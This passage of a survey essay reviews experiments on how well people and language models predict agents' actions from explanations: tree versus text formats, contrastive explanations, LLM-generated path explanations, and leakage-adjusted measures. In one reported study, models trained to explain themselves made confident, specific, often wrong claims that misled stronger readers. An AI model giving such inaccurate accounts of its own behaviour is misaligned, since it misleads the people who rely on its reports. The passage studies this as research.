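Booth and colleagues compared eight forms, all presented as indented lists in English. The agents drove on a highway, sorted casualties in an emergency or played chopsticks, a game in which players add the number of fingers held up on one hand to an opponent's hand. Twenty-five people each answered 60 questions about whether an agent would take a certain action in a certain situation. The researchers made some agents behave badly, such as a car that merged left when there was a vehicle to its left, so participants couldn't rely on common sense.

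Participants answered correctly 92.6% of the time and took 32.5 seconds per question on average. The domain affected their accuracy, speed and confidence (p < 0.001 for each). Formula size affected speed and confidence but not accuracy. Disjunctive normal form had no significant advantage on any measure.

Booth and colleagues tested six logical properties against three measures, and three of the 18 results passed the usual 5% threshold. Negating whole groups of conditions affected accuracy (p = 0.046), another property affected time, and a third affected confidence. About one result in 18 would pass by chance, so none of the three is strong evidence. The interviews give better support for the negation result, since 23 of the 25 participants said that "none of" was hard.

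People may have struggled more with judging each condition than with the logic that connected the conditions, and the effect of domain may have little to do with familiarity. Seventeen participants called chopsticks the hardest domain, and it was the only one that required addition. The emergency rules required checking whether a number, such as a pulse, fell within a range.

Size made no difference to accuracy, but only among formulas that people were willing to read. The researchers had planned to include two more forms, but their formulas were so long that people in the pilot studies were unwilling to work through them.

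### Length, new terms and repetition

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied the complexity of *decision sets*, which are lists of independent rules. The rules described what invented aliens liked to eat or which medicines worked for them, so nobody had prior knowledge of the subject. Under a typical rule, an alien might get dairy or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy when it is raining.

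In the three tasks, participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and said whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer to that check. The table shows how much each kind of complexity changed the time taken for correct answers.

| Change to the decision set | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line (2 to 10 tested) | +1.0 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
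| One more term in each line's outcome (2 or 5 tested) | +1.6 seconds | +2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept (1 to 5 tested) | +5.9 seconds | +6.0 seconds |
| Concepts spelled out in the rules instead of defined separately | −7.9 seconds | −13.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions (2 to 5 tested) | +0.9 seconds | +1.9 seconds |

Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds. Repetition had no significant effect. According to the paper's text, the two effects of size were significant only for food, but in its table of p-values they pass the corrected threshold only for medicine.

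The comparison between concepts and lines is uneven because participants had to work through every new concept to reach the answer but could skip most of the extra lines. Some of the difference therefore reflects how many steps a reader has to take, not just how difficult the new terms are.

It is more surprising that separate definitions make an explanation harder to follow, since programmers often name a condition to make rules shorter. In the highway policy, a writer could define "boxed in" as "the car ahead is close and the left lane is not free", and then write "if boxed in and the right lane is free, move right". The rule is shorter, but the reader has to look up what "boxed in" means. This may not apply to terms that people already know or use often. Lage and colleagues suggest testing both cases.

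No kind of complexity significantly affected accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants may have coped with harder rules by taking longer. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left only 367 of the 900 people recruited. This probably removed the people most likely to make mistakes with long rules.

People made more mistakes when judging the effect of a changed fact than when predicting the recommendation. A prediction test alone can therefore overstate how easily people can use a set of rules to work out what would happen in a slightly different situation.

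### How far down the answer lies

Experiments with decision trees also suggest that the steps a reader must take matter more than the amount on the page. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people questions about animal-classification trees with 3 to 11 leaves. Moving the answer further from the top slowed people significantly in 13 of 18 comparisons when they used a tree to classify an animal. Adding leaves slowed them only when the answer was not close to the top.

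The same survey includes a rare comparison of format with other factors, although it relies on ratings. Participants rated how much easier one tree was to understand than another, from 0 (no difference) to 3 (much easier). The ratings were 2.31 for a drawn tree over a plain-text version, 1.92 for a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10, and 1.54 for meaningful names over meaningless ones. Format mattered most, but each figure comes from a single pair of trees, and a larger difference in size could have outweighed it.

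When people checked statements against a tree, negated statements took longer and led to more mistakes. This effect was larger than that of any feature of the tree's structure, including depth, leaves and the number of branches at each test.

This could help explain why simplifying the text brought no reported benefit in the highway experiment. Replacing an "otherwise" with a condition such as "if the left lane is not free" spares readers some matching but adds a negation. If the text used in the experiment did this, the two effects could have cancelled out. But Piltaver and colleagues put the negations in the questions, not in the explanation, so their result supports this only indirectly.

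Longer paths can also cause mistakes. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the output of a tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a small neural network. They analysed the answers of 930. People were right 77% of the time with trees, 64% with the regression and 60% with the network, where guessing would give 50%. With trees, accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. Reaching a leaf at depth 5 took 17 operations in one example, and reaching one at depth 10 took 32.

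Depth could matter because each additional test is another chance for error. If a reader gets each test right 97% of the time, with independent errors, they will get all three tests on a short path right 91% of the time, but all ten on a longer path only 74% of the time. The reader may still arrive at the right action by luck, since several leaves can lead to the same action.

The trees in that experiment tested numbers with names like "a" and "b", so readers couldn't tell when a result was implausible. Some explanations of real agents have the same problem. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) asked people to infer an Atari agent's action from simple models of 16 features that a neural network had extracted from the screen. Such features have no everyday names.

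### Describing only the differences

Describing only how a policy differs from one the reader already knows makes an explanation shorter, but the reader then has to remember the old policy. Suppose a passenger knows the invented highway policy, and an update makes the car slow down instead of moving right when the car ahead is close. A complete tree for the new policy has seven leaves. A *contrastive* explanation needs only three: if the car ahead is close and the left lane is not free, the passenger's car slows down; in the other two cases, it does what it did before.

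Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, found no case in which a contrastive explanation was significantly better than a complete one. Participants first memorised how a character called Alice moves through a maze. She goes up in the lower half and down in the upper half, and stays where she is if something blocks the way. Participants then used a decision tree to predict the moves of another character, Bob. In the complete version, every leaf gave a move. In the contrastive version, some leaves meant "same as Alice".

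Small trees had a depth of 3 and four or five leaves, and large trees had a depth of 5 and nine or ten leaves. The researchers chose policies that produced every combination of sizes. They kept 51 of the 87 participants after practice questions.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Rated easier | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete | 86% | 80% |
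| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference | 90% | 80% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. The contrastive version scored higher when it was the shorter of the two, but by only about four people. Halving the size of the tree seems only to have made up for the extra difficulty of the contrastive form.

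Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind may have made the task harder. Her policy was fairly easy to remember, which helped the contrastive version, because it was very short and participants had just learned it. But the complete trees were also small enough to fit on a screen. A contrastive tree with five leaves might well help if the complete tree had hundreds, but the experiment didn't test trees of those sizes.

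### How quickly the rules multiply

A complete tree of depth d has 2^d leaves and 2^d − 1 tests, because each extra level doubles the number of leaves. A prediction uses only d of those tests.

What readers have to pass over depends on the format. In the invented templated text, each test adds eight words and each action adds two. If larger policies followed the same patterns as that text and the code listing, and every leaf were equally likely, the counts would be:

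| Depth | Tests per prediction | Leaves | Words in the templated text | Words passed over, on average | Lines of code | Lines passed over, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 72 | 23 | 22 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 312 | 135 | 94 | 42 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 10,232 | 5,075 | 3,070 | 1,525 |

At depth 10, a reader of the paragraph who answers "no" to the first test has to find the 512th "otherwise". In the code, the matching "else" is on line 1,536, but indentation makes it easier to find. In the drawn tree, the reader only has to follow a line to the other side.

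These counts suggest that the tree's advantage over text should grow with depth, but the drawing also gets wider. If each leaf takes up two centimetres, a tree of depth 3 is 16 centimetres wide and a tree of depth 10 is about 20 metres wide. At that size, code might work better, at least for programmers, because an editor can hide the blocks that don't apply.

The highway experiment tested only one tree, of depth 3, so it can't show whether the tree's lead grows, shrinks or reverses with larger policies. The other experiments add little evidence on this, because Lage and colleagues stopped at ten lines, Narayanan and colleagues stopped at ten leaves, and Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to large trees.

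Real decision trees are rarely complete, which can make them easier to use than their size suggests. Suppose the first test in a highway-driving tree leads directly to "keep going" in 90% of states, and the other states need ten tests. The average prediction then takes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 tests. In an experiment on such a tree, how hard the explanation seemed would depend largely on which clips participants saw.

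Designers can also make the tree smaller. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) describes fitting trees of up to 1,024 leaves to neural networks, then removing branches while checking the reward. The tree for cart pole, a pole-balancing task, was cut to six leaves without losing performance. For a version of lunar lander, the average reward was 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 163.5 with 126 and 206.4 with 32. Rewards varied so much between runs that the increase from 126 leaves to 32 may be due to chance.

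Ringer and Tokic used the number of leaves as a proxy for readability and say that user studies still need to test this measure. They also measured reward rather than fidelity to the network, so a six-leaf tree may be easy to follow but predict the wrong action if the network still controls the agent.

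## Can software write the explanation, or take the prediction test in place of people?

A large tree is hard to read in any format, but understanding one action requires only one path through it. A language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, can turn that path into a short explanation. In one experiment, people predicted an agent's next action much better with such explanations than without them. Having language models take the prediction test is cheaper than recruiting people, but software may easily do what people find hard.

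### How a language model explains one action

Zhang Xi-Jia, Guo and colleagues built a system of this kind for *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They tested it mainly on a search-and-rescue game set in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer removes rubble and a medic rescues victims, some of whom are under the rubble. The system explains an action in three steps:

1. It fits a surrogate tree to the agent with the DAgger algorithm.
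2. It finds the path through the tree for the current state and uses a template to write each test on the path as a sentence.
3. It gives a language model the rules of the game, three sample explanations, the sentences from the path and the agent's action, and asks why the agent acted as it did.

One sample explanation shows how much the third step can leave out. The engineer moves one room east, and 29 of the path's 32 conditions are negative, such as "engineer is not in room (3, 2)". The explanation, which a person wrote as a model answer, mentions rubble two rooms to the east and suggests that the engineer is going to remove it.

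That purpose is a guess, because the path lists only facts about the rooms and the agents. Another of the 32 conditions is that room (3, 4) contains rubble, and moving east also brings the engineer closer to that room.

Although Zhang and colleagues describe their method as needing only observed states and actions, DAgger also requires knowing what the agent would do in states that the surrogate reaches. Someone with only a recording of the agent's past behaviour therefore could not run this version.

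The trees matched the agent's action in 83% to 96% of states in search or rescue tasks, 78% in the video game Pac-Man, and 75% in BabyAI, a game about finding an object in a grid. When the tree's action differs from the agent's, the system gives no explanation. This stops it from justifying an action the agent didn't take, but it leaves about a quarter of actions in BabyAI unexplained, and those may be the ones that would surprise a user most.

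### How well people predicted with these explanations

Twenty-nine people, mainly university students, took part in the user study. They watched an animation of an agent's moves and predicted its next one. Then they read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed wrong, and predicted again. The explanations were of four kinds:

- **Path-based text:** the language model's explanation of the path.
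- **Sample-based text:** a language model's explanation based on examples of the agent's states and actions, without a tree.
- **Templated text:** the conditions on the path, written out by the template.
- **Human-written text:** an explanation by an expert.

People predicted significantly better with path-based text than with templated text, sample-based text or no explanation. The paper reports the differences as odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4.

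The paper's main text and appendix give the same three ratios but assign them to different comparisons. The table shows both versions, along with the accuracy each would imply if people were right 80% of the time with path-based text, a figure used only for illustration.

| Path-based text compared with | Odds ratio, main text | Implied accuracy | Odds ratio, appendix | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
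| No explanation | 4.0 | 50% | 14.2 | 22% |
| Templated text | 18.1 | 18% | 4.0 | 50% |
| Sample-based text | 14.2 | 22% | 18.1 | 18% |

If the main text is right, people did worse with templated text than with nothing. If the appendix is right, templated text helped them.

The appendix fits the standard errors better. People always made their first prediction without an explanation, so there were about four times as many answers without an explanation as with any one kind of text. The comparison with no explanation should therefore be the most precise, and the ratio the appendix gives for it, 14.2, has the smallest standard error. The same comparison also has the smallest standard error in the appendix's two analyses of how false statements affected predictions. So templated text probably helped, but less than path-based text did. Settling this would require the original data.

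In both versions, sample-based text appears to have been no better than no explanation. The size of the advantage is also uncertain in both, with 95% confidence intervals of about 6 to 33 for the ratio of 14.2, 5 to 61 for 18.1, and 1.5 to 11 for 4.0. As in the highway experiment, the comparison with no explanation also includes any benefit of a second try.

The study found no significant difference in prediction accuracy between path-based and human-written text (p = 0.455), but this is weak evidence that they work equally well, because only 16 pairs of answers differed in whether they were correct. That p-value corresponds to a 10–6 split, and even a 12–4 split would not have been significant.

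People's preferences again differed from their performance. They preferred human-written text to path-based text (p < 0.001) but didn't predict significantly better with it. They predicted far better with path-based text than with sample-based text but had no significant preference between the two. In interviews, some participants said they had noticed that a sample-based explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but had accepted it because it could have been true of a different agent. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study of the same game, found that its 32 participants preferred the language model's text to templated text but didn't prefer human-written text to the model's.

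Participants' marks on the explanations were not significantly related to which statements were false. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect false statements, but their estimate is very imprecise. The odds ratio is 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 10, so the data don't rule out that people were fairly good at detecting them.

### Why this doesn't contradict the highway result

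In the highway task, people predicted better with a tree diagram than with text. In the search-and-rescue study, the best explanations were text, but no one was shown a tree diagram, so the study can't show whether text would have worked better than one.

The explanations in the search-and-rescue game also covered much less of the agent's policy. Each highway participant received the whole policy, including the rule that gave the right answer. Search-and-rescue participants read about one action and had to predict the next, which may depend on a different path through the tree. Knowing the agent's purpose helps with that prediction, because an engineer heading for rubble two rooms away will probably keep going in the same direction.

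Path-based text usually suggests a purpose, while templated text only lists conditions. The language model's explanations may therefore have helped people mainly because they included a guess at the agent's purpose, rather than because they were more fluent. Adding one sentence about the agent's purpose to the templated text would test this.

A drawing of the same path might not have helped much. A single path has no other branches to skip, so the reader would still have to read a chain of up to 32 conditions, most of them negative.

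Language models can also summarise a whole policy. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe an agent's goals, how it explores and how it makes decisions. In the user study, 75.5% of participants preferred these summaries to explanations that demonstrate the agent's behaviour. Given the highway and search-and-rescue results, we can't take this preference as evidence that people would predict better with the summaries.

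### A language model as the test-taker

Zhang and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 predict the agents' next actions from explanations it wrote itself. The agents followed one of three hand-written strategies: rescuing victims and clearing rubble as soon as they found them, searching every room first, or moving along a fixed route. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right. Each figure for the first two strategies comes from 20 states.

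| Strategy and situation | Explanation from the path | Explanation from samples | Explanation from the current state alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, goal more than one step away | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Rescue, current action reaches the goal | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| Rescue, action fits both strategies | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Search, goal more than one step away | 95% | 60% | 65% |
| Search, current action reaches the goal | 80% | 45% | 50% |
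| Search, action fits both strategies | 90% | 5% | 30% |
| Fixed route | 40% | 65% | 35% |

The 40% for rescuing agents shows the limit of explaining one action at a time. Once the engineer has entered the room with the rubble, its last goal is complete, and its path there may be of little help in predicting what it will do next. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the model the current state as well as the path.

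When an action fitted both strategies, GPT-4 tended to answer as if the agent were rescuing. It was therefore right about most rescuing agents without any information about their policy, and wrong about most searching ones. A person who predicts a car by imagining a sensible driver does something similar, so the choice of test cases matters as much for software as for people.

Averaged over the six rescue and search situations, GPT-4 was right 78% of the time with explanations from the path, 55% with explanations from samples and 58% with neither. The three conditions rank in the same order for people, whichever version of the odds ratios is correct. The comparison is loose, because people without an explanation had only the animation, while GPT-4 always had something it had written.

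This agreement doesn't mean that GPT-4 could replace people in a comparison of formats. GPT-4 wrote its path-based explanations from the same kind of list that made up the templated text. It could pick out the useful condition from dozens of negative ones, while people did much better once it had done this for them. A language model used to compare the two formats might therefore find little difference between them. The paper has no results for GPT-4 predicting directly from the list, so this remains untested.

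Software and people also judged the explanations differently. GPT-4o, a later model, ranked path-based text above sample-based text in most settings, while the participants had no clear preference. But only GPT-4o had a correct explanation to compare the texts with.

A language model can take the prediction test more independently if it didn't write the explanation. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a language model experiments with a driving simulator before explaining a car's action. For up to ten rounds, it can remove another car or make it turn, and see what happens. The researchers tried five language models as writers. Another model, Claude 3.5, then read each explanation and chose the car's goal and next action from four options.

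| Explanation | Next action correct | Goal correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% |
| Written without the simulator, average of five writers | 53% | 52% |
| Written with the simulator, average of five writers | 57% | 66% |

The simulator's effect on next-action accuracy varied widely depending on who wrote the explanations, which the averages don't show. It raised Claude's accuracy from 27% to 64% with explanations by the model Llama and from 59% to 73% with those by GPT-4.1, but lowered it with those by the other three writers. Each of these figures has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so most of the changes could be due to chance. The researchers also picked the round whose explanation Claude had rated highest, which could make the simulator look more helpful than it would be in ordinary use.

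Claude often rated explanations low because they left out exact times and distances. Gyevnár and colleagues note that people may find such details unnecessary, and they plan to compare Claude's scores with those of human participants.

### Measuring the policy as a program

Another approach uses no human readers. Kohler and colleagues rewrite policies as plain Python code and measure the code's running time and size. They did this for about 40,000 policies, which they had distilled from neural networks for tasks ranging from pole balancing to Atari games. The policies were decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests combine several numbers), linear policies (which compare weighted sums), and small neural networks.

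Trees came out as easier to follow than neural networks when the researchers measured running time, but when they measured size, some networks came out as easier than trees with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy balanced reward and simplicity best on every task. A small neural network did best on lunar lander, and a tree did best on Pong. None of the distilled policies reached the target score on the Atari game Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers.

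Kohler and colleagues compared the measures with earlier user studies but did not test them on people. In those studies, people found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. Running time is consistent with that result. Size sometimes is not, but the researchers count this in the method's favour too, because it matches Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to survey than a deep tree. This is weak validation, because when two measures can give opposite results, one of them is likely to match almost any earlier claim.

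One of their own examples shows where computer time and human effort differ. In the mountain car task, the agent has to drive a weak car up a hill, and a linear policy computes one score for each of its three actions from the car's position p and velocity v:

- 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At position −0.5 and velocity 0.01, the scores are about −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the agent takes the third action. A person has to do six multiplications to work this out, but would need only a glance with a tree whose only test was whether the car was moving to the right. A computer multiplies two numbers almost as fast as it compares them, so running time understates the difference in effort for a person.

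Other experiments partly support the measures. Slack and colleagues found that people made more mistakes with trees as the number of operations rose, and running time roughly measures that number. But Lage and colleagues found that separately defined terms slowed people down, which running time would barely reflect because a computer can look up a stored value almost instantly.

A more basic limit is that the method can't distinguish between explanation formats. A tree diagram, a paragraph and a code listing of the same policy all become the same program after the rewriting, so they get the same running time and size. The measures can show that one policy is simpler than another, but they can't detect any of the differences between formats that the highway experiment found.

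### Predicting answers to changed inputs

Much of the recent work that uses software as the reader is about language models that explain their own answers. Researchers usually measure *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's output when the input changes, as in Hase and Bansal's test.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked whether dolphins swim. The model answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to answer yes when asked whether starfish swim. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the second answer is correct.

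The same test works for a local explanation of an agent. Suppose the invented highway car slows down and the explanation is "because the car ahead is close and both neighbouring lanes are full". A reader can infer that the car would probably not have slowed down if the left lane had been free. But the reader can't tell whether it would have moved left or kept going, because that depends on whether the car ahead is slower. With the full tree, the reader can predict that too.

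In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a program predicts the model's answer to a changed question twice, first from the original question and answer, then with the explanation added. Software has an advantage over people because it can start the second round with no memory of the first, so any improvement comes from the explanation and not from a second try. The highway experiment could not separate these two causes.

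It is less clear which people such a program represents. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) instructs a language model to act as someone with a limited background in machine learning, then asks it whether changing some inputs would make a prediction higher, lower or similar. The instruction can change how the model answers, but it doesn't give the model a person's limited memory or patience, which probably account for much of the trouble people have with long text. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as readers, so researchers can compare the two.

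The same explanations can help some readers predict behaviour and mislead others. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined how language models explain their own mistakes and unusual behaviour. Five other models, from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8, read a transcript with or without the explanation and predicted how the behaviour would change under different conditions. Before training, the models' explanations helped none of the five readers. After researchers trained the models to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

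A possible reason is that the stronger readers already predicted well from the transcript, so a false claim could only make their predictions worse, while the weaker readers had less accuracy to lose. People differ in the same way. An engineer who knows an agent well might do worse with an explanation that helps a newcomer, and testing with a single software reader would show only one of these effects.

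### Agents that are themselves language models

People's predictions are harder to test for a language-model agent, such as a program that fixes software by reading files and running commands, than for the highway car. The agent's state may be a long record of everything it has read and done, and its actions may include free text. Similarly, someone who knows that a language model's news summaries include the key event can predict that its summary of a report on the 2024 Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but not the exact wording. A fair test would have to ask about the kind of action, such as whether the agent will edit a file or run a test.

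These agents can state a reason or a plan in words, which researchers can compare with what the agents do. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues have language-model agents play games and record a structured reason for each action, as well as their changing beliefs about their opponents. The researchers then check these records against information from the game.

None of these works compares formats for predicting a language-model agent's next action. Researchers could do this by showing people the same stated plan as a checklist, a paragraph or a flow chart. They would first have to measure how often the agent follows its plan, because that limits how well people can predict from the plan in any format, just as fidelity limits prediction from a surrogate tree. An agent can abandon its plan after any step, whereas researchers can improve a tree's fidelity by fitting a better one.

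## Does a correct prediction show that the explanation was understood?

Most of the experiments so far count a correct prediction as a success for the explanation. The reasoning behind this has two premises and a conclusion:

- Understanding a policy includes knowing what the agent does in given states.
- A prediction test measures that knowledge.
- Therefore, an explanation that makes people's predictions more accurate helps them understand the policy.

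Hase and Bansal write that someone who can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs understands why the model produces its outputs. That doesn't follow. A commuter who has memorised the timetable can predict every bus without knowing why the buses run at those times. If understanding includes prediction, it follows only that people who can't predict an agent don't fully understand it.

The weaker conclusion is easier to defend, because knowing what an agent will do is useful even to someone who doesn't know why. But it holds only if people's accuracy comes from the explanation rather than from guessing, and the explanation describes the agent accurately.

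### Following rules without knowing their purpose

With a complete explanation, people can predict what an agent will do without understanding what its rules are for. A reader can follow the branches of the invented highway policy to "move right" without knowing that this rule keeps the car from getting stuck. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people mostly found the right output even though the labels were meaningless.

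One defence is that following the rules is what Lipton meant by simulatability. It is also enough for a passenger who only wants to know whether the car is about to change lanes.

Someone who has predicted the car's actions only by following the branches has no basis for guessing what it will do when the rules change. For example, if engineers retrain the car to save fuel, someone who knows that the old rules were meant to keep up speed can guess that it will now overtake less.

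Purpose also matters when an explanation shows examples instead of rules, because readers then have to extend the examples to new states. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied how 147 people did this. Participants saw an agent's actions in selected states and predicted its actions in nine others. In one task, the agent chose between four treatments for a disease, based on a patient's test results. In the other, it moved across a grid of coloured tiles, each colour with a different reward.

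A reader can use the examples to predict actions in at least two ways. One is imitation, which means finding the most similar example and predicting the same action. Another is to infer the agent's goal and predict the action that would best achieve it. The researchers made a separate summary for each approach, choosing examples that would help a computer using that approach to reconstruct the agent's policy.

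| Task | Summary made for imitation | Summary made for inferring goals | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% |

In the treatment task, 78% of participants described imitating and only one described inferring a goal, which is consistent with the imitation summary's better result. In the grid task, the choice of summary made no significant difference, but the reader's approach was strongly related to accuracy. The 20 people who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitating.

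Participants chose their own approach, so the more careful ones may have been both more likely to look for a goal and better at predicting. Still, the results make it risky to judge a summary by accuracy alone, because a low score may mean only that readers generalized from the examples in a way the designer didn't expect.

A correct prediction can also come from a false theory. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told it responded only to the colours of the tiles. Participants using this theory would have predicted correctly whenever a rewarding tile lay towards the centre.

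### Guessing from common sense

People can also predict correctly without using the explanation, for instance by imagining what a sensible driver would do. Hase and Bansal balanced their test cases to make guessing harder, and they required people to answer every question. Otherwise, an explanation that covered only a few cases could have looked good because people skipped the rest. Their participants were undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

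Before seeing any explanations, people correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. Of the five kinds of explanation, only two clearly helped:

- **LIME**, which approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum of a few features, raised accuracy on incomes by 11.3 percentage points (p = 0.014).
- **Prototype explanations**, which show a similar known case, raised accuracy on changed inputs by 9.5 points (p = 0.032).

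These are two of 20 comparisons, so one of them could easily be due to chance. Most of the estimates also have a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even so, the results show how much of a raw score can come from something other than the explanation.

An explanation may not help people predict what a model will do in a new case that doesn't meet the explanation's condition. In one example, the model had rated a review positive, and one explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. The changed review had "teary" instead. The explanation applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so people could not use it to predict the new rating.

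Even when the cases are balanced, people or programs may guess a model's outputs correctly because they make the same mistakes it does. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a classifier's outputs. The classifier got half of the test cases wrong, so always giving the true answer would have scored 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% without any explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. To reach 70%, they had to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors.

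The content of an explanation sometimes made little difference to the score. For a classifier that told dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method's explanation linked dentists with words like "dentistry" and "teeth", while another's listed words about professors and scholarship as evidence against the label "dentist". Both methods averaged 71.2% on this set of professions. Explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong.

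Researchers can still defend prediction as a test if they measure how much the explanation adds. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, calculate what share of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 90% removes half of the errors, a normalised gain of 50%. A rise from 40% to 50% is also ten points, but the normalised gain is only about 17%.

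Mayne and colleagues had 18 language models answer questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Other language models then predicted the answers for similar patients. The explanations produced normalised gains of 11% to 37%, so they contained information that helped with prediction.

Any gain in accuracy also depends on the questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports an experiment in which 28 people predicted a language model's answers to changed questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers out of 700. Accuracy rose by six points when the change added background facts to a question, but fell by two points on one set of questions written by a language model. Participants' average confidence also rose with explanations, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.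 Such a rise in confidence would have improved the score on the highway experiment's main measure.

### When the explanation contains the answer

An explanation can improve predictions just by stating what the agent does, which researchers call leakage. For example, "The car slows down because the car ahead is close" tells the reader what the car does, even if the stated reason is false.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, developed a measure that corrects for it. They used a language model as the reader and had it predict each output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the reader can predict the output from the explanation alone, they count the explanation as leaking. They then calculate how much the explanation improves on the input alone, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the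 two results:

LAS = ½ (average gain for non-leaking explanations + average gain for leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. Accuracy rises by 40 points, from 60% to 100%, for those 90 and falls by ten points, from 50% to 40%, for the other ten. The average gain across all 100 explanations is 35 points, but the LAS score is (40 − 10) ÷ 2 = 15 points because it weights the two groups equally.

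An explanation that scores well before the correction can score badly after it. In one task, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. One model's explanations allowed the reader to predict 93.7% of its outputs, but their LAS score was −15.8, compared with 4.3 for explanations written by people.

An explanation that leaks the answer can still be a good one. By the same measure, explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another, because it is hard to give a good reason for an answer without revealing it. Hase and colleagues therefore control for leakage rather than rejecting every explanation that leaks.

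To check the measure, three of the researchers took the language model's place as the reader for 600 cases. Their judgements of leakage agreed fairly well with the model's (a rank correlation of 0.53), but their scores for individual explanations agreed less well (0.29). In a separate test, crowd workers' ratings were more closely related to whether an explanation leaked than to whether it helped the reader predict, which is another reason not to use ratings in place of a prediction test.

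The LAS score has its own weaknesses. It gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight, so if 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the remaining 3%. If all of them leak, the score can't be calculated. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that counting leaking explanations can also reward empty ones. The paper uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A useful explanation lists relevant facts, such as that people can ride horses, while an empty one only repeats the question as a statement or gives the answer.

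| Measure | Relevant facts | Facts plus the answer | Question restated as a statement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gain in accuracy | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | Undefined | 0.131 | Undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

The scales differ, so scores can be compared only within a row. *REV* (2022) presents a measure that compares an explanation with a sentence that merely combines the question and answer. Of the four measures, only RORA ranks both explanations with relevant facts above both empty ones. To calculate it, Jiang and colleagues find the words that reveal the answer. They then create versions of the explanation with those words changed, and train the reader to predict correctly from all the versions, so that it learns not to rely on those words.

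Hiding the names of the possible outputs doesn't solve the problem either. When Poché and colleagues replaced names like "surgeon" with "Class 0", the best-scoring explanation only showed which name belonged to which number, not how the classifier made its decisions.

Leakage is much less of a problem for a decision tree of a whole policy. Someone who sees the highway tree without seeing the traffic can't tell which of its eight leaves applies. A high score with a tree therefore shows that people can follow it, but not that they grasp its purpose.

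### When people understand but answer wrongly

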